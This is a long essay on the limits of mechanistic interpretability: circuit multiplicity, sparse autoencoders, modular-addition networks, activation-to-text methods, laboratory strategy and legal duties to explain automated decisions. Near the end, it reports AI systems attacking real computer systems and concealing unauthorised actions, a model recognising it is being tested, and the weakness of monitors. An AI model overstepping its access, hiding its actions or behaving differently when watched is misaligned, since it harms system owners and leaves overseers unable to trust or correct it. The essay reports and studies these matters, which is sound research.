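Two circuits can share few connections and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied copying in five language models from the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The model is given a sequence of unrelated words such as A B C D, then some others, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. The researchers sorted words by how often they occur in the training data and used an automated method to find circuits for rare words, common words and those in between. The method removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. Repeated runs produced 75 circuits.

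The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and those for rare words were larger, but further tests by Bayat Makou and colleagues gave evidence against a separate mechanism for rare words. When they tested each circuit on words from the other groups, the connections found only for one group helped about as much as they did with that group's own words. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most groups were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Pasting activations from a run on rare words into a run on common words, or the reverse, did not disrupt the copying. Repeated searches gave different circuits even for words of the same frequency. A network often has several routes for the same information, and small chance differences in the data determine which one the search keeps.

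A test might find no difference because it can't detect one, so they also trained small networks on a task with two rules. One cue meant the network should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. In six of these networks, switching off components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. The same procedure then found circuits that differed in both their connections and what they did. This makes the result for copying much more convincing, although the test could miss differences in accuracy below about one to three percentage points, and it didn't cover features inside components.

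Other circuits may not be interchangeable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and it aims to guarantee stability. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which studies circuits as evidence for regulators, tested whether the varying circuits it found were functionally equivalent and found that they were not. Researchers therefore have to test for equivalence each time and can't assume it because it held in a few cases.

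### Do the same features appear twice?

Circuits depend on what a researcher counts as a part. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers use sparse autoencoders to find better units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first. It learns a dictionary of features and rebuilds each set of activations **h** as a weighted sum of a few of them:

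**h** ≈ *z*₁**e**₁ + *z*₂**e**₂ + … + *z*ₙ**e**ₙ + **b**.

Each **e** is a feature's direction in the space of possible activations, each *z* is how strongly that feature is active, and **b** is a constant. On any one input, nearly all the *z* values are zero. Researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the features the network uses.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features is complete and whether its features are indivisible. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, so it had been missing information. Others were more detailed versions of features it already had. They then trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, and it split a feature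 for Einstein into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

Their simplest example shows why dictionary size matters. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describes a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and describes the blue square with one. Training favours using fewer features at a time, so the larger dictionary tends to learn the nine combinations. Both dictionaries describe the same nine objects correctly, and the activations don't determine whether "blue square" is one feature or two.

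Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random numbers they started from. For Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30 per cent of the features in one large dictionary had a close match in the other. The figure was 42 per cent for a much smaller model. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a researcher with only one dictionary would have unknowingly missed those in the other. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

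Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, again changing only the starting numbers. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and about a tenth reappeared in 5 per cent or fewer. The unstable features mattered much less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing them did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words, whereas stable features more often corresponded to phrases and meanings.

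The unstable features changed individually from one dictionary to the next, but together they covered much the same region of the space of activations. Similarly, a walker can describe the same position by distances north and east or by distances north-east and north-west. To test whether such alternative descriptions could produce the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 80 independent features and 20 that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time. They also recovered the plane, but divided it up differently on each run. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

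As a control, they repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learnt nothing. Hardly any of its features were stable, but automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well. Reappearance is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the network learnt than a plausible description is. But whether features reappear also depends on the type of autoencoder. An older type had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed its input less accurately.

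### An experiment to separate the readings

Several explanations of a model may pass the same tests for at least three reasons. The tests may be too weak, so that a further experiment would rule out all but one explanation. The explanations may be equivalent, like the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics. Lagrangian mechanics describes a pendulum by its position and velocity, and Hamiltonian mechanics by its position and momentum. Anyone who knows the pendulum's mass can convert one description into the other, so it is hard to find any contradiction between them, although Méloux and colleagues treat the two as incompatible theories with identical predictions. Or the explanation may be indeterminate, meaning that two explanations contradict each other and nothing about the network makes either of them right, which would put researchers in the position of Quine's linguist.

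To find out which it is, a researcher needs an intervention for which two accounts predict different outputs. Two of the 24 interpretations from the second XOR network provide a good example. They agree about every neuron before the output. Call the last two of these neurons P and Q. When the network runs normally, it passes through these states:

| Inputs that are on | P | Q | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
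| neither | on | on | off |
| one | off | on | on |
| both | on | off | off |

One interpretation is that the output is on whenever P is off, and the other is that Q must also be on. Both fit the table because P and Q are never off together. A researcher can distinguish them by forcing P and Q off in the same run, using P's activation from a run with one input on and Q's from a run with both on. If the output is on, only the first interpretation fits, and if it is off, only the second does. The search by Méloux and colleagues used only activations that arise on ordinary inputs, so it kept both interpretations.

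Which explanations researchers can identify depends on what they can do to the model. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. With any fixed set of interactions, researchers can narrow the possible explanations only to a group that those interactions can't distinguish.

Running the experiment on every pair of the 45,543 interpretations would show which cause is responsible. If forcing the model into unusual states rules out most of them, the original tests were too weak. If some remain after every intervention, researchers should next look for a translation between them, like the one between the walker's two sets of directions. There would be real indeterminacy only if some of the remaining interpretations made conflicting claims and could not be translated into each other.

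It is reasonable to object to forcing states that never occur. What the network does when P and Q are both off plays no part in how it computes XOR, so the result may describe a mechanism the network doesn't use. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar dispute, in which critics said that some interventions activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism, while defenders replied that the resulting explanations still allowed people to predict and control the model. Whether the objection matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to know how the network handles its four ordinary inputs can regard the two interpretations as equally good, but an engineer who plans to remove Q needs to know which is right.

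The evidence so far suggests that most cases of multiple explanations come from weak tests or equivalent descriptions. Switching off each neuron in turn settles the case of A and B, a list of pushes explains many of Yavuz's alternative subsets, and much of the instability in autoencoders looks like a choice of directions within a fixed region. None of the experiments has produced two contradictory accounts that agree on every possible intervention. A realist will say that none could, because a network responds in one definite way to each intervention, and two accounts that predict every response correctly differ only in wording. Someone who thinks an algorithm is more than a pattern of responses will disagree, and no experiment on the network can settle the dispute.

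For large models, researchers first reach a more practical limit, which is that they can't test every combination of neurons. Testing every subset of a group of 12 neurons takes 4,096 runs for each question, and testing every subset of 300 would take about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Researchers can still run an experiment that decides between two explanations of a large model, but only if someone has already thought of both.

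## How much of real networks has been explained

An engineer responsible for a network needs to know how much of it researchers can explain, and whether the unexplained part shrinks with further work. Networks that do modular addition are the best ones to examine for an answer. Researchers have returned to them for several years, each time trying to explain what the previous account did not.

### Adding on a circle

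In modular addition, the count starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. With a modulus of 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add with a modulus of 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these, and after thousands more rounds of training it got nearly all the others right too. The researchers wanted to know what it had learnt in the meantime.

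It had learnt to treat numbers as angles. With a modulus of 7, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. Together they make 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the angle for 2. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

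where *a* and *b* are the two numbers and *w* is the angle of one step. It then gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

Answers next to the right one also score well, so the network repeats the calculation with steps of other sizes and adds up the scores. With two step sizes, the scores for 5 + 4 are:

| Possible answer | Steps of 51.4° | Steps of 102.9° | Total |
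| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The second step size increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The larger lead matters more with a modulus of 113, where an answer off by one would score 0.998 on the smallest step size. The network used five step sizes.

Removing any of the five step sizes from the network's output made its performance much worse, while removing others did no harm. The formula also accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the average loss, which measures how much probability goes to wrong answers, fell from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047. Both losses are too low for the network or the formula to have made even one mistake in the roughly 8,900 sums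 that were not used in training, so the formula gives the same answer as the network to every one of those sums.

But this explanation omits 5 per cent of the variation in the scores, and 79 of the 512 neurons don't closely fit a formula with a single step size. The formula's loss is lower than the network's, which suggests that it leaves out some of the interference in the real network. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm. This is fair if "the algorithm" means the trigonometry, but not if it means everything that the network's roughly 227,000 weights do.

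### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks add in a different way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method described above the "clock". They also trained networks with fixed attention weights, which removed the easiest way to multiply a sine by a cosine. These networks found the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For 5 and 4, this point is at 231.4°. For 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, it is at 51.4°, in the opposite direction from the centre. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza, so the network can work out the answer from which line the midpoint is on.

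The pizza method gives each answer the score

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is 0.90 for 5 and 4 but 0.62 for 0 and 2. A network that uses the pizza method is therefore less confident about some sums than about others with the same answer, while one that uses the clock method is equally confident about all of them. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. They found networks of both kinds, and some that ran several clocks and pizzas at once. The original explanation was still right about the network Nanda and colleagues studied, but researchers could not assume that it applied to other networks.

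Neither account explained how the layer of neurons in the middle of a pizza network turns a midpoint into an answer. Each neuron does something very crude, passing on its total input if this is positive and giving zero otherwise. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition without Black-Boxes*, realised that the layer approximates an integral:

∫ max(0, cos(θ − φ)) cos(2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ), with φ running over a full turn.

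Here θ is the direction of the midpoint, and φ is the direction a particular neuron responds to most strongly. Since θ is half of *w*(*a* + *b*), the right-hand side is proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), which is what the network needs. Midpoints on opposite sides of the centre give the same result, because adding 180° to θ doesn't change cos(2θ). Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. A few hundred rectangles don't give the exact area, but researchers can calculate a limit on the error. A compact proof needs this kind of limit to avoid testing every input separately.

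### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same algorithm, an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The ordinary theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 17 is the only number from 0 to 34 that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, but each step size still narrows the answer down to a rough group of numbers, and only the right answer belongs to every group. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), after comparing the shapes that groups of neurons trace out in hundreds of networks.

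This dispute is mostly about the word "algorithm". The unified account describes how a network combines several step sizes, and the clock and the pizza describe what it does with each one. A network can narrow down the answer as the unified account describes and still give less certain answers when its two inputs are far apart. The descriptions are therefore compatible, unless someone claims that only one of them describes the network at the correct level.

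Research on modular multiplication found a clearer mistake. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained to multiply use all frequencies equally, and did not attempt to interpret them fully. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they only appeared to do so because the frequencies were measured with a mathematical tool that suits addition but not multiplication. With a modulus of 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 5 by 4, we can add their exponents, 5 and 4, to get 9. The powers repeat after six, so the ninth power equals the third, which is 6. (The ordinary product, 20, also leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.) When researchers label the numbers by their exponents, they find that the network uses only a few frequencies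 and adds the exponents on a circle.

Work on addition has converged on an answer to its original question. Researchers still agree that the networks use waves of a few frequencies, and Yip and colleagues filled a gap in earlier accounts. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image-generating network, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the idea to other operations, such as combining rearrangements of objects.

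Researchers keep reopening the questions of how far the explanation applies and why training produces this solution. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) still called it challenging to comprehend fully how transformers do modular addition, "particularly from a theoretical standpoint", a year after Nanda and colleagues announced that they had reverse engineered one. Both statements can be true, because a theory of why networks learn to add this way also has to cover networks that nobody has trained yet.

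### What a circuit leaves out

Even the smallest version of GPT-2 has more than 100 million weights, so researchers have usually tried to explain one behaviour at a time. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how this model continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model prefers "Mary", and they traced this preference to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use that information to copy the remaining name. On their own, the 26 heads kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name.

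Wang and colleagues also devised a test of whether a circuit *C* is missing something. Take any set *K* of its parts, remove it from both the circuit and the whole model *M*, and compare the results. If the circuit is complete,

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small for every choice of *K*, where *F* is the average preference for the right name. A circuit for the two-input lender that contains only the income check would fail this test. If we remove that check from both, the whole program can still approve an applicant with a long credit history, but the circuit can't.

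GPT-2 small had backups of this sort. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copied the name, other heads copied it instead. The researchers included these backups in their circuit, which behaved much like the full model when they removed heads at random. But when they searched for the sets of heads whose removal was most likely to make the circuit and the model differ, they found some that made the two differ considerably. A circuit of 26 heads has 67 million possible sets, which is too many to test.

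Sparse autoencoders let researchers describe all the activations at one point in a model, but the features never add up to exactly the original activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations with a leading autoencoder's version of them usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people outside the field had missed this because papers reported the loss on a linear scale. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same on that scale as an increase from 4.5 to 5.0, but it is a much greater setback. Nanda agreed with the general point but thought it was hard to convert a loss into an amount of computing power.

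If an autoencoder's error consists of features it had no room for, a larger autoencoder should remove that error. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. A simple linear formula could predict about half of the error from the activations. The rest seemed to be of a different kind, because it contained fewer unlearnt features and was harder for new autoencoders to reconstruct. Larger autoencoders also mostly did poorly on the same passages of text as smaller ones. This is good evidence that larger autoencoders alone would not remove all the error, though another method might still explain it.

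### A quarter of the prompts

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) used diagrams called attribution graphs to show how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku led to a particular output. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, features for Texas helped activate features for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features made the model answer "Sacramento".

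The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had chosen the prompts themselves, and even a successful graph covered only part of the computation for one prompt, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the model they had explained. The graphs describe a more readable substitute for some of the model's layers, with extra terms for the substitute's errors. They also take each head's attention pattern as given, although that pattern is sometimes the most interesting part. A single graph could take hours to understand, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

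In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make models easier to explain by training small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. One model had to close quoted text in a computer program with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head then carries that information to the end of the text. The circuits in these models were about sixteen times smaller than those in standard models that performed equally well on ordinary text.

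Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their main experiments show that researchers can make a network easier to explain with enough extra computing power, but not how to explain the ordinary networks that people already use. For those, they suggested training sparse models that imitate parts of the ordinary ones, but had only preliminary results.

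Cammarata thinks ordinary networks were never as tangled as researchers feared. An automated study he began at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative directions) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He believes earlier tools made neurons look more tangled than they were. For example, one tool found "unrelated jobs" in a neuron for the Titanic because it looked only at the preceding words, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next.

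These figures are much more encouraging than Anthropic's quarter, but they measure whether researchers know what each neuron responds to, which doesn't explain how neurons work together. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job for a neuron and on which activations researchers ignore as too weak.

Weak activations may matter most in unusual situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to Goodfire's research, cites Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one type of model increased the loss by only 2.9 per cent. The response also points out that researchers originally wanted to reverse engineer models to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. A small average increase in loss on ordinary text is weak evidence about how a model will behave in those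 situations.

Any figure for the share of neurons that people can interpret also needs a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard statistical analysis of the time found brain areas that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. Interpretability methods can produce similar false positives, such as the descriptions that scored well on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

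### Activity translated into text

Some researchers now train a language model to describe a network's activations in ordinary sentences instead of listing its parts. Nobody can check these descriptions directly, because nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes. In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a second model therefore rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and the description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

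Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measured success as

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean).

A perfect description would score 1 and a useless one 0. Descriptions of activations in three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so they missed between a fifth and two fifths of the variation. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. Removing contradictions to make the descriptions more coherent lowered the score a good deal.

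The descriptions can identify things that affect the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to refer to a mouse instead, and used the second model to turn the edit into a change in the activation. Claude then stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although the intervention worked only about half of the time.

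Descriptions also helped them explain a fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the descriptions kept mentioning that language long before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the training data. An engineer who wants to fix the fault could reasonably call this explanation complete, even though it leaves out nearly everything else that happened inside the model.

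However, the descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. They could establish this only for claims about the text. A claim that Claude suspects it is being tested can't be checked against the text, so the researchers had to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether such claims became rarer when they made a test more realistic.

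A good score also doesn't show how the model produced the activation, because the method translates the state of one layer and leaves the steps before and after it unexplained. Other tools also leave part of the model unexplained. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to read out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. It works better partly because it discards groups of activations that give poor readings, but those activations are still part of what the model does.

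### What the laboratories now aim for

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the aim of interpretability research as an "MRI that would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". He thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track. By the end of 2026, neither Google DeepMind's interpretability team nor Anthropic's was mainly trying to explain models fully.

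Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025. Smith and colleagues explained that it would now work directly on problems that stand in the way of a good outcome from advanced AI, choose those where its skills were most useful, and judge its progress by experiments. Neel Nanda, who had reverse engineered the addition network, presented the change in a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Without a full account of the model, the researchers were able to suppress the activations associated with this recognition and check whether the model then behaved worse. Introducing an interview with Nanda, the podcaster Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead, and sees no path to understanding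 deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the researchers behind OpenAI's sparse models, replies that "the reports of AMI's death have been greatly exaggerated", where AMI stands for ambitious mechanistic interpretability. It cites progress in finding circuits that are simpler and have passed stricter tests. It also argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. The addition networks support this, since someone who knew only that two networks gave the right sums would have had no reason to expect one of them to be less certain when its inputs were far apart.

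*the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers have to beat cheaper methods that never look inside a model, the work that survives will be whatever wins that comparison, whether or not it produces understanding. The essay says natural language autoencoders fail because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and because the description may be invented. This is too harsh, since descriptions led researchers to the faulty training data behind the language switching. But the essay is right that success on a practical task doesn't measure how much of a model researchers understand, because a team could get better at catching misbehaviour and still leave most of the model unexplained.

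Anthropic made its own change largely out of urgency. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and that investigators need to find out why. People have mostly monitored models by reading their written reasoning, but this may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this translation, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

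### Not yet or never

These decisions are about how to use researchers' time. Lindsey's reasons would justify the change even if a full explanation were certain to arrive in twenty years, because people are using the models now. Nanda's more pessimistic view is a forecast of what researchers will manage to do, and no laboratory has offered a proof that full explanation is impossible.

It would be hard to prove this from failed attempts, because another description might succeed where the known ones fail. The multiplication networks looked irregular until somebody relabelled the numbers. Cammarata reports a similar experience with InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer, but after improvements to the design, with no change to the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy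 to interpret. Relabelling the numbers explained the original networks, whereas redesigning InceptionV1 produced a new network that was easier to explain. OpenAI took the same approach as the redesign with its sparse models. Training a clearer model can't help a bank explain decisions that its old model has already made.

There is some evidence that the last part of what remains unexplained will be much harder to explain than the first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so if ten times as much training adds ten percentage points, the next ten points need ten times as much again. Engels and colleagues found that part of the error in sparse autoencoders persisted in larger ones. Both results concern particular methods, and other methods may do better.

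It is even harder to tell whether researchers are explaining a growing share of language models, because the figures measure different things in different models. Wang and colleagues explained 87 per cent of the preference for a name, Anthropic a quarter of prompts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues 60 to 80 per cent of the variation at one layer, and Cammarata 90 per cent of neuron poles. These figures don't form a trend, and subtracting them from 100 doesn't show how much is left to explain. Gross and colleagues counted the values that their explanations left unexplained, which would allow a fair comparison from one year to the next, but their networks only pick the largest of four numbers.

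## What the law asks an explanation to do

A bank that refuses a loan may owe the applicant an explanation by law, whereas a research team can stop explaining a network when it runs out of time or interest. If the applicant complains that the explanation is inadequate, a court has to decide how much would have been enough. Courts faced this question about human officials long before they faced it about machine learning models, and they answer it by looking at what the reader needs the reasons for. The newer laws on automated decisions take much the same approach.

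### How much an official has to say

Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Romany Gypsy, had lived since 1985 on her own land west of London, in breach of planning rules. The land was in the Green Belt, where the authorities allow inappropriate development only in "very special circumstances". A planning inspector found such circumstances in her status as a Gypsy, the lack of another site for her, and her chronic ill health, and let her keep her mobile home there. The local council challenged his decision, and the Court of Appeal overturned it, partly because it wanted "a much fuller analysis" of why her hardship outweighed the planning policy. In *South Bucks District Council v. Porter* (2004), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restored the permission.

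The other four judges agreed with Lord Brown's summary of the law. Reasons must enable the reader to understand why the official decided as he did and what he concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". They can be brief and don't have to mention every relevant consideration. A challenge succeeds only if the inadequate reasons have substantially prejudiced the person who complains. Lord Brown thought the inspector's letter was easily good enough. He wrote that other people might have decided differently, "but there is no mystery as to what moved the inspector."

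An earlier judge, Lord Bridge, had described three ways in which poor reasons normally cause this kind of harm. They may leave a reader in substantial doubt about whether the decision was lawful. They may also leave a refused developer unable to judge whether a different proposal would succeed, or an opponent unable to tell how the decision will affect later applications. Readers need the reasons to make these judgments, and once they can make them, the official doesn't have to explain further.

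This standard requires a limited form of uniqueness. Sir Thomas Bingham, another judge whom Lord Brown quoted, asked whether a decision left "genuine as opposed to forensic doubt" about what the official had decided and why. A determined lawyer can raise forensic doubt about almost any text. The reasons have to rule out genuine doubt, such as doubt about whether the inspector had misunderstood the policy. The standard doesn't require exactness. Nobody could work out from the letter what the inspector would have decided if Mrs Porter's asthma had been milder. It doesn't require finality either, since the council could still ask why ill health should outweigh the Green Belt.

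The House of Lords also confirmed that a more important decision doesn't require a higher standard of reasons. How much detail an official must give depends on what the parties disagreed about. Even so, judges often disagree about how much is enough. In all four planning cases about reasons that had reached the House of Lords in recent years, the first judge rejected the complaint, the Court of Appeal accepted it, and the House of Lords rejected it.

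Planning law doesn't bind a private bank, but we can apply the same test to the bank's refusal letters. "You have neither a high income nor a long credit history, and we require at least one" would pass, because the applicant can understand the decision and judge her chances next time. "Your score was too low" would fail. A court could also have someone rerun the bank's program to check the letter, but it can't rerun a planning inspector's reasoning.

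### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it gave her also seemed wrong, since it showed her credit standing as very good.

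A court in Vienna appointed an expert to decide what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. Such a disclosure would be close to an exact explanation, since anyone with the formula and the intervals could calculate the score for any applicant.

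The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not readily understand either. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

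That is a counterfactual explanation. When Wachter and colleagues proposed the method in 2017, legal scholars were still arguing about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation, since the word "explanation" appears only in its preamble. The Court has now called it "a genuine right", reasoning that Article 22 of the GDPR lets someone in CK's position express her point of view and contest the decision, which she can hardly do without understanding the reasons for it.

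Neither the exact formula nor a complete description of every step is enough on its own. The explanation must still truthfully describe what the company "actually applied". The Court said that if the company's real assessment differed from the result it had reported to CK, the company had to explain how it reached the real one.

CK may not be able to check the explanation herself. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much she may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law doesn't allow this. A judge may therefore examine an exact formula while CK receives a few plain sentences. This seems sensible to me, because the judge can check that the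 sentences are true and CK can use them.

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously affect someone. A company that only supplies a score can still fall under it. In an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that scoring someone is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to give them a contract (Mondaq, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*).

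If the two-input lender's program refuses our applicant without human involvement, the bank could meet its duty in one sentence: "We used your income and your credit history, and either a high income or a long history would have led to approval." A letter that mentioned only income would be true but inadequate, because the Court requires an explanation to show which of her data the program used. If the program had three hundred inputs, the bank could list them all and still choose which changes to tell her about. The word "meaningful" doesn't settle that choice. The Court noted that the Dutch and Portuguese versions of the law use words meaning "useful" and the Romanian version uses one meaning "relevant", and it treated these meanings as complementary, but many facts about a large model could be useful, relevant and true.

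### Three readers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate provisions for the person affected by a decision, the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") and the authorities. Its strictest rules are for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope explains in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, so our lender's program is high-risk.

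Article 86, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, lets the applicant ask the bank, as deployer, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The bank owes her this even if another company built the program. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant who suspects age discrimination could meet that condition.

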